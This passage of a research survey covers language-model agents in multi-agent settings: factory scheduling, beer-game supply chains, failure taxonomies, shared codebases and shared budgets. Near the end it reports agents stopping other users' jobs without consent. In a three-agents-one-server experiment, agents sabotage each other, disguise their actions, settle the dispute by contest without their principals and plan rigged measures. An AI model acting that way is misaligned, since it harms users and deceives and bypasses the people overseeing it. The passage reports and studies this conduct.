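where $P$ is the share of tasks solved. They put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates that they report give slightly lower values. Independent agents solved 37.0 percent of tasks, which gives $0.630/0.534$, or 1.18. Centralised teams solved 46.3 percent and decentralised teams 47.7 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for single agents, so their ratios are within about 2 percent of 1.

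On average, checking mostly brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. The factors of 4 to 17 didn't help predict success once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination, so they are weak evidence about how often a team will fail. More structure also brought new mistakes. The rate of errors from misread messages and conflicting assignments was 1.8 percent in centralised teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams, where the workers also talked to each other. A later section classifies such failures more fully.

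### Compliance checks that got worse with more agents

More opinions can even worsen results on a task that mostly involves applying rules. Tuan (2026), in *Dynamic Coordination Strategy Selection for Enterprise Multi-Agent Systems*, gave four models 30 business tasks from six industries. Each model worked as a single agent and in three kinds of team, which reached a consensus, held a debate or merged several proposals. Running each combination three times produced 1,440 answers, which another language model scored from 0 to 1.

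The single agent scored highest with all four models at checking whether a case complied with fixed rules, though Tuan had predicted that consensus would work best. Its lead over consensus ranged from 0.04 with OpenAI's model to 0.10 with Google's Gemma.

To find out why, Tuan examined the 62 compliance answers in which a team scored at least 0.05 below the matching single agent. The scoring model marked all 62 as citing regulations or sanctions lists incorrectly, and about half as misstating or omitting a required obligation. More than a third were at least 50% longer than the single agent's answer. A threshold in a regulation leaves little room for different perspectives, so combining proposals mainly added irrelevant or incorrect rules.

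The scores depend on the judge, Claude Sonnet, which was also one of the four models tested. Tuan had GPT-5.1 rescore a third of the answers, and the two sets of scores correlated only moderately (0.40). In the new scores, the single agent still came first on compliance checks with three models, but consensus won by 1.00 to 0.945 with OpenAI's model. For the other four types of task, the best arrangement varied from model to model. The evidence supports using one agent for a plain rule check, but is too weak to rank the arrangements in general.

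Some factory decisions are simple rule checks, such as whether a cell has a working machine and a free place in its buffer. Ordinary software can make these checks from the plant's data, and a debate between agents would only add delay and chances for error.

### From simulated scheduling to real plants

Wang and colleagues based the simulated events on published operational data, and their factory includes many of the disruptions that affect real schedules. But in their main results they compare language models only with each other. A plant manager would also want to compare them with an optimiser, a program that searches systematically for a good schedule, or with a simple rule such as "take the job with the earliest due date first". Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether a run of 62 time units is good or poor. Ten jobs with four operations each are a small problem for a modern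 optimiser, at least if the processing times are known. Breakdowns would soon make its schedule out of date, but the plant could rerun the optimiser after every event.

Language models may be more useful for writing such programs than for replacing them. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a scheduling program using only open-source tools. The test problems included the job shop, in which every job visits a set of machines in a fixed order, and a flexible version in which jobs can use alternative machines. On both, the program beat the best published results of commercial optimisers. It also beat two of them, CP Optimizer and Hexaly, when all three had the same budget on the same workstation. On the job-shop problems, it improved on the best known result in all ten test cases and proved two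 of its schedules optimal.

In that arrangement, the model produces a program before production starts. The program then makes the schedule, and engineers can test it on past data and run it repeatedly without calling a language model for each decision. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026), a survey, describes related work on job shops where conditions change during production. One method, SeEvo, uses language models to design the rules that determine which job each machine runs next. The survey also covers a small model trained on 120,000 examples to solve job-shop problems directly, which is closer to the approach in DESBench. In classic job-shop problems, however, all the jobs and processing times are fixed in advance, so success on them doesn't show how a program would handle a breakdown.

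DESBench is therefore better evidence about how rules of authority can fail than about which protocol a plant should adopt. Whether language models or other software make the decisions, a right to refuse can stall a factory, and a summary can hide the one fact that matters. But the size of these effects varied between models in the benchmark, and the models had to answer without reasoning, a restriction that a plant would have no reason to impose.

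A more convincing test would run the same jobs and breakdowns under an earliest-due-date rule, an optimiser that reschedules after every event, a single model with access to the full state, and each of the four teams. The due-date rule would be easy to add because DESBench already accepts controllers that follow fixed rules. The clock should keep running while a controller decides, and the score should count unfinished jobs at a fixed time. An optimiser that knows all the breakdowns in advance could estimate the best possible schedule, which would show how much room for improvement the simpler methods leave.

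## Supply chains: orders that swing more than demand

A factory's jobs come from other firms' orders, which can be a poor guide to what consumers are buying. In a supply chain, each firm usually knows only what its direct customer orders, and goods take time to arrive. Orders can then vary much more than sales to consumers, and the variation tends to grow with each step away from the shop. Chen, Drezner and colleagues write in *The Bullwhip Effect* that executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name for this pattern. Shoppers bought the company's nappies at a fairly steady rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to the company fluctuated even more.

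### Four firms in a line

The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, reproduces the effect. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player ships its customer's order if it has enough stock, and decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain. The factory orders from its own production line. Only the retailer knows what consumers buy, and the players may not talk to each other.

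In a common version of the beer game, an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each week, a player pays 50 cents for every case in stock and a dollar for every case it owes its customer. Consumers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

A player who forgets about beer that is already on its way can turn a small shortage into a large surplus. Suppose the retailer is eight cases short and orders eight extra. The extra cases take three weeks to arrive, so the shortage remains for the next two weeks, and the retailer orders another eight extra each week. Eventually, 24 extra cases arrive to fill a gap of eight. Meanwhile, the wholesaler has received much larger orders than usual, has probably run short itself, and has ordered even more.

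John Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed orders from the beer game and found that players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, showed that firms can amplify orders even without this mistake, for four reasons: they forecast demand from the orders they receive, combine their orders into large batches, stock up when prices are low, and inflate their orders when they expect a supplier to ration goods.

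### How a forecast amplifies demand

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how much variation the first cause adds. Each week, the retailer in their model orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to a target (an *order-up-to policy*). The target covers expected demand over the lead time, the $L$ weeks between placing an order and receiving it. The retailer forecasts weekly demand by averaging demand over the last $p$ weeks.

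Without safety stock, the target is $L$ times this average. Each order $q_t$ replaces what the retailer sold last week and adds any change in the target. If $D_t$ is demand in week $t$, then

$$q_t = D_{t-1} + \frac{L}{p}\,(D_{t-1} - D_{t-p-1}).$$

If demand in each week is independent of the other weeks, it follows that

$$\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(D)} \ge 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}.$$

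Suppose the lead time is two weeks, the average covers five weeks, and sales rise from 100 cases to 110 for a single week. The average goes up by 2 and the target by 4, so the retailer orders 114 cases. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average and the retailer orders 96. The formula gives a variance ratio of $1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12$.

The ratio is exact if the retailer holds no safety stock, and a lower bound if it holds safety stock that it adjusts to recent forecast errors. *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) later derived an equality in place of the bound. The original derivation also assumes a fixed lead time and allows $q_t$ to be negative, which means the retailer can return unwanted goods free of charge. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, free returns made little difference. The ratio is somewhat smaller if busy weeks tend to follow busy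 weeks.

In a longer chain without shared data, each firm above the retailer treats the orders it receives as its demand. Each stage multiplies the variance by at least 2.12, so four stages multiply it by at least $2.12^4$, or about 20.2. The true figure in this model is about 37.7, because each unusually large order leads to an unusually small one five weeks later, and the next firm amplifies that pattern too.

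If the retailer shares its sales data, every firm can forecast from what consumers buy. Lead times then add up along the chain, and the increases in variance no longer multiply. The factory's total lead time is eight weeks, so the formula gives $1 + 16/5 + 128/25 = 9.32$. The table gives each firm's order variance as a multiple of demand variance, with no safety stock.

| Firm | Not shared, lower bound | Not shared, exact | Demand shared |
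|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 5.12 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 13.52 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 20.20 | 37.70 | 9.32 |

If weekly demand typically varies by 10 cases either side of its average, the factory's orders vary by about 61 cases when the firms don't share data and 31 when they do. Even with sharing, orders vary more than demand because every firm still adjusts its target to each new forecast.

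A fixed target would remove the effect, since each firm would order only what it had just sold. But the firm would often run short if demand rose permanently. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five reduces the bound for four stages from 20.2 to 2.2, but the forecast then takes 20 weeks to catch up fully with a lasting change.

### Language-model agents against student teams

A language-model agent doesn't follow an ordering rule unless someone gives it one. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had four agents play the beer game, each with information about its own firm only. In some runs, a central program also sent every agent the current consumer demand, and a budget cap limited each agent's spending. The table compares the agents' average total costs over 20 weeks with those of student teams at Georgia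 Tech.

| Players | Own information only | With shared demand and budget cap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 652 |
| Student teams | 3,207 | – |

The best arrangement had supply chain costs 80 percent lower than the average student team's. With an older model, GPT-4o mini, costs were more than twice the students' when the model had only its own information.

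However, the student average is a poor baseline. The eleven teams' costs ranged from 696 to 8,785, with a median of 1,735, and the average leaves out a twelfth team whose costs reached 208,920. GPT-5 mini with only its own information was a third cheaper than the average but more expensive than seven of the eleven teams. Qwen's lead is more convincing, because its cost of 652 is below the best team's and 62 percent below the median. It is unclear which small Qwen model this was, because the paper's detailed cost table lists it as Qwen2.5 3B.

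Long and colleagues compare the agents with students, but not with an order-up-to policy or another standard ordering rule. Their results therefore can't show whether a company would benefit from replacing its inventory software with a language model.

### Identical games with very different costs

An earlier article by the same team, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, claimed that the newest models "overcame the bullwhip effect". The 2026 paper is more cautious because it also examines how much the results vary. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with each model, using the same demand and instructions every time. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the average.

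| Players | Average cost | Worst game | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with budget cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Language models choose their answers partly at random, so an agent may order five cases too many for no particular reason. Its supplier can't distinguish this from a rise in demand and adjusts its own orders. Differences between games were small at the retailer and much larger at the distributor and factory, and they also grew from week to week. Long and colleagues call this the *agent bullwhip*. They divide the variance of a firm's orders into two parts:

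$$\text{Var}(q) = \text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[q \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}(q \mid D)\big].$$

The first part comes from changes in consumer demand $D$. The second comes from the agents' own choices and remains even if demand is the same in every game. When Long and colleagues held demand at four cases a week, orders still varied widely, especially at the firms furthest from the consumer. Sharing demand data mainly reduces the first part.

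Long and colleagues then tried to average out the randomness by asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer. Costly games remained about as frequent. They conclude that the model's ordering policy is poor, for instance because it neglects goods already on the way. But a consistently poor policy would produce the same orders in every game, so the model's answers must also have varied enough that the most common one changed from one set of samples to the next.

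Joint training worked much better. One model practised all four positions in simulated games with random demand, and training reinforced orders that led to lower costs than in other games of the same batch. Four copies of the model then played one position each, with only that firm's information. When each position had its own model, trained only on that position's costs, the team did worse than with no training.

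Long and colleagues attribute this difference to information about costs across the whole system. But the most successful joint version also based each position's reward on its own later costs. The difference may instead have arisen because the positions shared a model and learned from each other's games in only one of the two set-ups.

The budget cap is simpler, but it limited spending to twice the total consumer demand, which a real firm doesn't know in advance. If demand tripled, the cap would block orders the firm needed.

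Happily.ai's own test suggests that a more capable model doesn't guarantee good ordering. In *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, the company reports that agents using Claude Opus 4.8 ran up 2.6 times the costs of human teams over 32 weeks. At worst, the agents' factory ordered ten times the real demand. The account seems to describe a single game, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on average.

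### Shared stock data and one better agent

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents know each other's stock levels and backlogs. Consumer demand each week was a random whole number from 0 to 8, and each team played 32 games of 20 weeks. The table gives the variance of the firms' orders, along with results for human players from an earlier study at two American universities. For comparison, the variance of consumer demand was 6.67.

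| Players | Median, not shared | Median, shared | Mean, not shared | Mean, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | 39.4 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 29.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
| People, first university | 20.5 | 17.6 | 8,434 | 4,347 |
| People, second university | 30.9 | 19.8 | 1,148 | 4,647 |

Sharing data reduced the median for every group, but never to the level of demand. The human means are hundreds of times higher than most medians because a few players placed enormous orders. At the second university, the mean quadrupled with shared data while the median fell by a third, so a reader who saw only the mean would think sharing had made the swings worse.

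Long and colleagues found instead that sharing stock levels helped little and often made the swings worse. Telling agents the current consumer demand reduced costs by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini even more, but newer models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone. The two studies used different models and demand patterns, so a firm would have to test which data help its own agents.

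Improving a single agent can also raise the cost of the whole chain. Jiang and colleagues replaced one agent in a team with a stronger model from the same company. When the stronger agent was the wholesaler, distributor or factory, its own costs fell, but total costs rose unless the agents shared their stock data. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to self-interest, but each agent's assigned goal was to minimise its own costs, so the conflict was built into the game. Like Sterman's players, the agents also gave too little weight to goods already on order.

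### Simple rules and trained policies

Jiang and colleagues also tested an ordering rule that sets its stock target from recent average demand, and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect. They count this against the rule because they want to imitate human behaviour, but it would be an advantage for a firm that wants steady orders.

Two sets of policies trained by reinforcement learning significantly amplified swings in orders. One training method used information from the whole chain, so joint training doesn't always produce steady orders. Both methods rewarded each firm for its own profit.

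Trained policies can also learn batch ordering, one of the habits that Lee and colleagues described. In *Collaborating in a competitive world* (2025), a trained retailer facing low demand placed large orders at regular intervals and waited for the stock to sell. The policies in *Iterative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ordered less as stock increased and stopped above a certain level, much like the standard hand-written rule used for comparison. Most of the models were less consistent at very high or very low stock levels, because such levels were rare in training. A sudden jump in demand could push a firm's stock into that range.

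### A town that hardly reacted

A group of agents can also react too little. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked and shopped, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could change. Regmi and colleagues compared two-week runs with few tourist arrivals to runs with 12 times as many.

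Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy town as in the quiet one, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each took in 3.07 times as much. Total wages were 1.03 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance. Wages were therefore 20 percent of revenue in the busy town, compared with 90 percent in the quiet one. In both towns, owners changed about 0.3 percent of the 3,981 menu prices.

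Money given directly to agents went mostly unspent too. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7 percent of it 13 simulated days later. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall.

Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that prices in their simulation are slow to change partly by design. They didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would make a difference. Two weeks is a short time, and many real cafés would keep the same menu for longer. The results come from one simulated town with eight or nine runs per condition, so they are weak evidence of a general tendency.

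Another result is harder to attribute to slow prices. About 97 percent of the agents' invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited the number of conversations. The agents received a clear error message thousands of times but did not measurably change how often they sent invitations.

### Testing for both kinds of error

A test of ordering agents should cover constant demand, a lasting increase and random variation. Under constant demand, orders should settle. After a lasting increase, the tester measures how far orders overshoot the new level and how many weeks they take to reach it. These measurements would also reveal a team that hardly reacts. Under random variation, the tester compares the variance of each firm's orders with the variance of demand. In all three cases, the tester compares the agents with an order-up-to policy that has the same information.

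All the agents should play together in at least some of the games. In *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a language model runs only the retailer, while the other three firms follow fixed rules. This setup makes it easier to judge one agent but can't show how four agents amplify each other's mistakes.

The number and length of the games matter too. If one game in 50 goes badly wrong, a tester who runs 30 games has a $0.98^{30}$, or 55 percent, chance of missing the problem, and needs 149 games for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Short games can also miss slow changes. In the simulated town, the correlation between the agents' wealth rankings at the start and the end was 0.96 after two weeks, so the rankings seemed almost fixed, but it fell to 0.75 in the one run that lasted 26 weeks.

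## Language-model agents that share a codebase or a budget

Language-model agents that edit the same program or spend from the same account can interfere with each other more directly than firms in a supply chain, which affect each other only through orders and deliveries. One agent can overwrite another's work or spend money another had planned to use. These agents also plan and argue in ordinary language, and the software around them logs every message and action. Researchers can read this log, called a trace, to find out where a team went wrong.

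### Fourteen ways to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). To build it, six experts read 150 traces from five open-source systems and noted every kind of failure they found, without starting from a list. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, so this took each expert over 20 hours. Three annotators then refined the definitions over three rounds, each time labelling five new traces independently and discussing their disagreements.

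Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high, but they had just spent hours settling the definitions together. A later round used traces from two systems that had not been used to develop the definitions, and kappa was still 0.79.

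OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 traces from seven systems. In a check against the experts, it agreed with them on 94 percent of labels. That figure is high partly because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces, so annotators often agree by both answering "absent". The model's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. This implies that chance alone would have produced 74 percent agreement. The model found 77 percent of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was a false alarm.

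The table lists the 14 failure modes and their shares, as reported in the latest version of the paper. The shares add up to 100 percent, so they are proportions of all failures, not the proportion of traces that contained each mode.

| Category | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising that the task is over | 12.4% |
| | Breaking the task's requirements | 11.8% |
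| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Guessing instead of asking | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
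| | Checking only partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

In one trace from the first category, two agents worked on a maths problem about gift bows that omitted the amount of ribbon available. One agent correctly replied that the problem was unsolvable. The other kept sending the same instruction to continue, because the system's design included no stopping condition.

In a trace from the second category, a supervisor worked with an agent that operated a phone app. The phone agent knew the required username format but didn't mention it, and the supervisor didn't ask. They kept trying to log in until the task failed.

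For the third category, the paper describes a chess program written by ChatDev, a simulated software company in which agents act as managers, programmers and testers. The program passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but no agent checked it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable.

### What the labels leave open

MAST catalogues the weaknesses of individual agents as much as failures of coordination. Many of the failures it lists, such as repeating steps, ignoring requirements and checking work badly, can happen with a single agent. Even in the category about misalignment between agents, the most common failure is an agent whose actions contradict its own reasoning. The rest of that category makes up only 19 percent of all failures.

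A label also describes what happened without establishing why. If an agent lacks a fact, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or the software may have cut off the conversation. A task can succeed despite a labelled failure. In ChatDev, incorrect checks occurred in 20 percent of the successful examples and 25 percent of the failed ones. In another system, MetaGPT, agents broke the task's requirements twice as often in successful examples as in failed ones.

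Changing a system and running it again gives better evidence about what causes failures. Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's role descriptions so that only senior agents could end a discussion, which raised the success rate from 25.0 to 34.4 percent. When they instead let the process repeat until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, the rate was 40.6 percent. The test had only 32 tasks, so these rates represent 8, 11 and 13 successes. A similar redesign of a team of maths agents produced a significant gain with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4.

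The failure shares are weak evidence about newer teams, because most traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The mix of failures also varied by system. One often stopped too early, while another tended to repeat steps, so a different set of systems would have produced different shares even with the same models.

### Two features in one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of agents with a single agent on 652 programming tasks. MAST lacks this comparison, so it can't show how much a team loses by dividing the work. In each CooperBench task, two agents each add one feature to the same open-source program. The features are compatible, but in 77 percent of tasks the reference solutions conflict in the code. Each agent works on its own copy, can read only its own feature's description, and can message its partner at any time. Software then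 merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. In the single-agent baseline, one agent adds both features.

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about a quarter of the tasks, which the paper describes as roughly half the single agent's rate. The drop is slightly smaller in its detailed counts. GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone and 183 as a pair (42 percent fewer), and Claude completed 307 alone and 168 as a pair (45 percent fewer).

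In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline was inevitable if each extra agent brought its own feature, since all the features had to succeed. But if features succeeded independently, the two-agent result would imply an 83 percent success rate for each, and all four would succeed 47 percent of the time, well above the 30 percent observed.

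The agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages, with little benefit. After an ordinary merge, 20.4 percent of GPT-5 pairs succeeded with messages, compared with 13.9 percent without. But automatic tools could repair many of the clashes that messages prevented, and after these repairs the success rate was 27.9 percent with or without messages. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. In one failed task, two agents carefully divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and the code merged without a conflict but didn't work.

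They also read 50 failed traces to find the cause of each failure:

- In 42 percent, an agent had a wrong *expectation* about its partner. For example, one agent heard exactly where its partner would insert new code, then worked as if that code would not exist.
- In 32 percent, an agent broke a *commitment*. One promised a check at particular lines and later reported it as done, but the merged program didn't contain it. Its partner had no access to its copy and couldn't verify the claim.
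- In 26 percent, *communication* itself failed, for instance when an agent asked its partner to choose between two approaches and got no answer.

Some successful pairs avoided these problems by agreeing on exact line ranges, or by one agent offering the other a choice between fully specified plans. Conflicts were less common when an agent sent a plan in its first message (29.4 percent, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise), although agents that plan early may be better at the task in other ways.

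A pair of agents can avoid this loss. *Relic* (2026) repeated the comparison on 47 tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One agent solved 26 tasks and two ordinary peers solved 13, so the gap was as large as before. Two peers using Relic's organisational framework, which has no fixed leader, solved 28. Their two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but their improvement over ordinary peers is much less likely to be.

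### Up to 80 agents building a game

In another of its multi-agent experiments, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Each group ran on one of five Claude models. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared code, an agent opened a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that someone then had to merge into the main version.

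Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that agents had merged by the end and how much the agents shared code. An agent's code sharing in a file is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. Its overall score is an average that gives more weight to the files it contributed to most. For example, if an agent wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another, its sharing is 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second, and its overall score is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. A score near zero means that other agents wrote very little of the code in the files the agent mainly worked on.

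Agents running the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files but merged few of their changes. In teams of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and left most of them open. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, but largely because each agent stayed in its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged a large share of their changes while editing the same files relatively often.

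Keeping to one's own files can work well. Some of the successful pairs in CooperBench divided up files this way, and a good division of labour reduces the need to coordinate. It becomes a problem when the parts have to fit together and nobody works on connecting them. The game experiment can't show whether Sonnet 5's approach led to a better product, because every group's game was bad. The games ran at speeds unsuitable for people and had confusing interfaces. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

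Large groups did better when the agents didn't depend on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a task in which one agent missing a flaw doesn't spoil what another has found. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Separate agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 with about a quarter of the computing. In the code that both methods searched, they used about the same amount of computing per flaw. The methods had only 12 flaws in common, so an operator could gain from using both.

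### Several users, one resource

The agents in these experiments all worked towards one product. In an office, each employee may have their own agent, and the agents compete for the same computing budget or meeting room. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this case in four simulated settings with 77 scenarios, 74 of which will form a public benchmark called MAMUBench.

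- *Computing budget:* Agents for 4 to 16 researchers submit jobs overnight. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), but the budget is 100 million.
- *Merge queue:* Agents for four programmers each want to fix and merge a pull request before a release. There isn't enough time to test them all. This setting isn't part of the public benchmark.
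- *Clinic:* Between 17 and 52 agents contact a fully booked clinic for their patients. Fitting in an urgent patient means moving a routine appointment and rebooking that patient.
- *Group order:* Agents for 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a trip, and one person has a specific request, such as paying more so that others pay less.

In each setting, a team with one agent per user was compared with a *coordinator*, a single agent that acted for everyone. The table shows how close each came to the best possible outcome in the first three settings. For the clinic, the score is the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while rebooking the displaced patient.

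| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For the group order, the coordinator fulfilled the specific request about twice as often as the team did. In all four settings, the coordinator received every user's requests, while each agent in a team started with only its own user's requests. The gap therefore reflects missing information as well as difficulty working together.

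### A different remedy for each setting

When agents shared a computing budget, many did nothing. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. The agents also used tokens on jobs that never finished. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, which improved the results at every team size. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, Claude teams with four or eight users beat the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

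OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because the score counts the total value of finished jobs, regardless of whose they are. An employer might accept some lost jobs in exchange for a higher total, but a researcher who loses a night's work probably wouldn't. The counts depend on Sonnet 5's judgements of what counted as consent, which nobody checked against human judgements.

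Teams sharing a merge queue merged pull requests in an order that had little to do with the requests' value, but they didn't need a lead to fix this. A team with a lead reached 97 percent of the best outcome, and Opus 5 agents without one did about as well when they knew the release manager's priorities. Sonnet 5 agents also had to be told to drop the last pull request.

In the clinic, teams whose agents couldn't message each other did as well as those whose agents could, or better, with every model except one of OpenAI's. Agents without messaging still had the calendar and shared patient notes, which contained much of the information they needed. The main problem with the Claude models was that they tended not to move routine appointments. When agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, Opus 5's had often booked a later day, while Sonnet 5's offered a waiting list, self-care advice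 or the emergency department.

This changed when the teams were told to insist on a same-day booking, act on information even if it came from another caller, and book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then succeeded with 95 percent of patients and Sonnet 5 teams with 92 percent, both better than their coordinators. But the coordinators apparently worked without these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team beats a single agent given the same instructions.

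In the group orders, agents placed the order too early. In at least 94 percent of completed runs, someone had sent the specific request to the agent that placed the order, but the message had reached that agent's context (the text the model works from) by the time it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent. An agent could therefore check out while messages were still waiting. The agents also overrode other people's choices in about two thirds to three quarters of runs.

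To test remedies, Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs in which Claude teams had failed, this time with a change. Letting only a lead check out made almost no difference. When agents couldn't check out until they had read their messages, 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs and 62 percent of the failed Sonnet 5 runs succeeded. But 46 and 30 percent succeeded when repeated without any change, so a tester who skipped this control would have greatly overestimated the remedy's effect. Written rules against overriding others or checking out early also helped, but the teams still performed well below the coordinator.

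A lead therefore helped with the computing budget, was unnecessary in the merge queue and was useless for group orders. An operator has to find out how its own team fails before choosing a remedy, and finding out can be expensive. Running the 74 scenarios once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

### Three orders for one server

The requests in these scenarios compete but leave room for a reasonable compromise. Anthropic also tested instructions with no reasonable compromise. Three agents running the same model each had to rewrite a program on one server in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Behaviour the company had observed in real use inspired the experiment, which ran for 120 episodes of up to four hours with each Claude model.

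All the models quickly treated the others' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They shut down each other's programs, restricted each other's access and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Conflicts were resolved in one of three ways: by *force*, when one agent locked the others out; by *passivity*, when all but one gave up; or by *truce*, when all three agreed on a way out, such as standing down. Some episodes ended without any of these resolutions.

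Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. The 98 percent counts how episodes ended, so it includes some in which a Mythos 5 agent first locked the others out and later reversed this. A more capable model can also take forceful action faster, so a person might have little time to notice and step in.

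How agents end a conflict also matters. In many of these episodes, they removed their sabotage, explained the contradiction and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents held a performance contest to choose the language themselves, instead of leaving the choice to the people in charge. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, considered how to propose measures that looked neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to a contest.

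### Lack of skill, lack of information and contradictory orders

A poor team result can come from agents that aren't good enough at the work, from facts that don't reach the right agent, or from orders that nobody could carry out together. The single-agent baseline helps to separate these. If $V^*$ is the best possible score, $V_c$ the coordinator's and $V_t$ the team's, then

$$V^* - V_t = (V^* - V_c) + (V_c - V_t).$$

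The first difference on the right is the loss when one agent receives all the requests itself, and it mostly reflects the agent's skill. The second is the additional loss from using a team. With the shared computing budget, Opus 5's shortfall of 70 points splits into 36 from the first difference and 34 from the second. Sonnet 5's shortfall of 88 points splits into 68 and 20. Sonnet 5 appears to lose less from working in a team, but only because its coordinator had fewer points left to lose.

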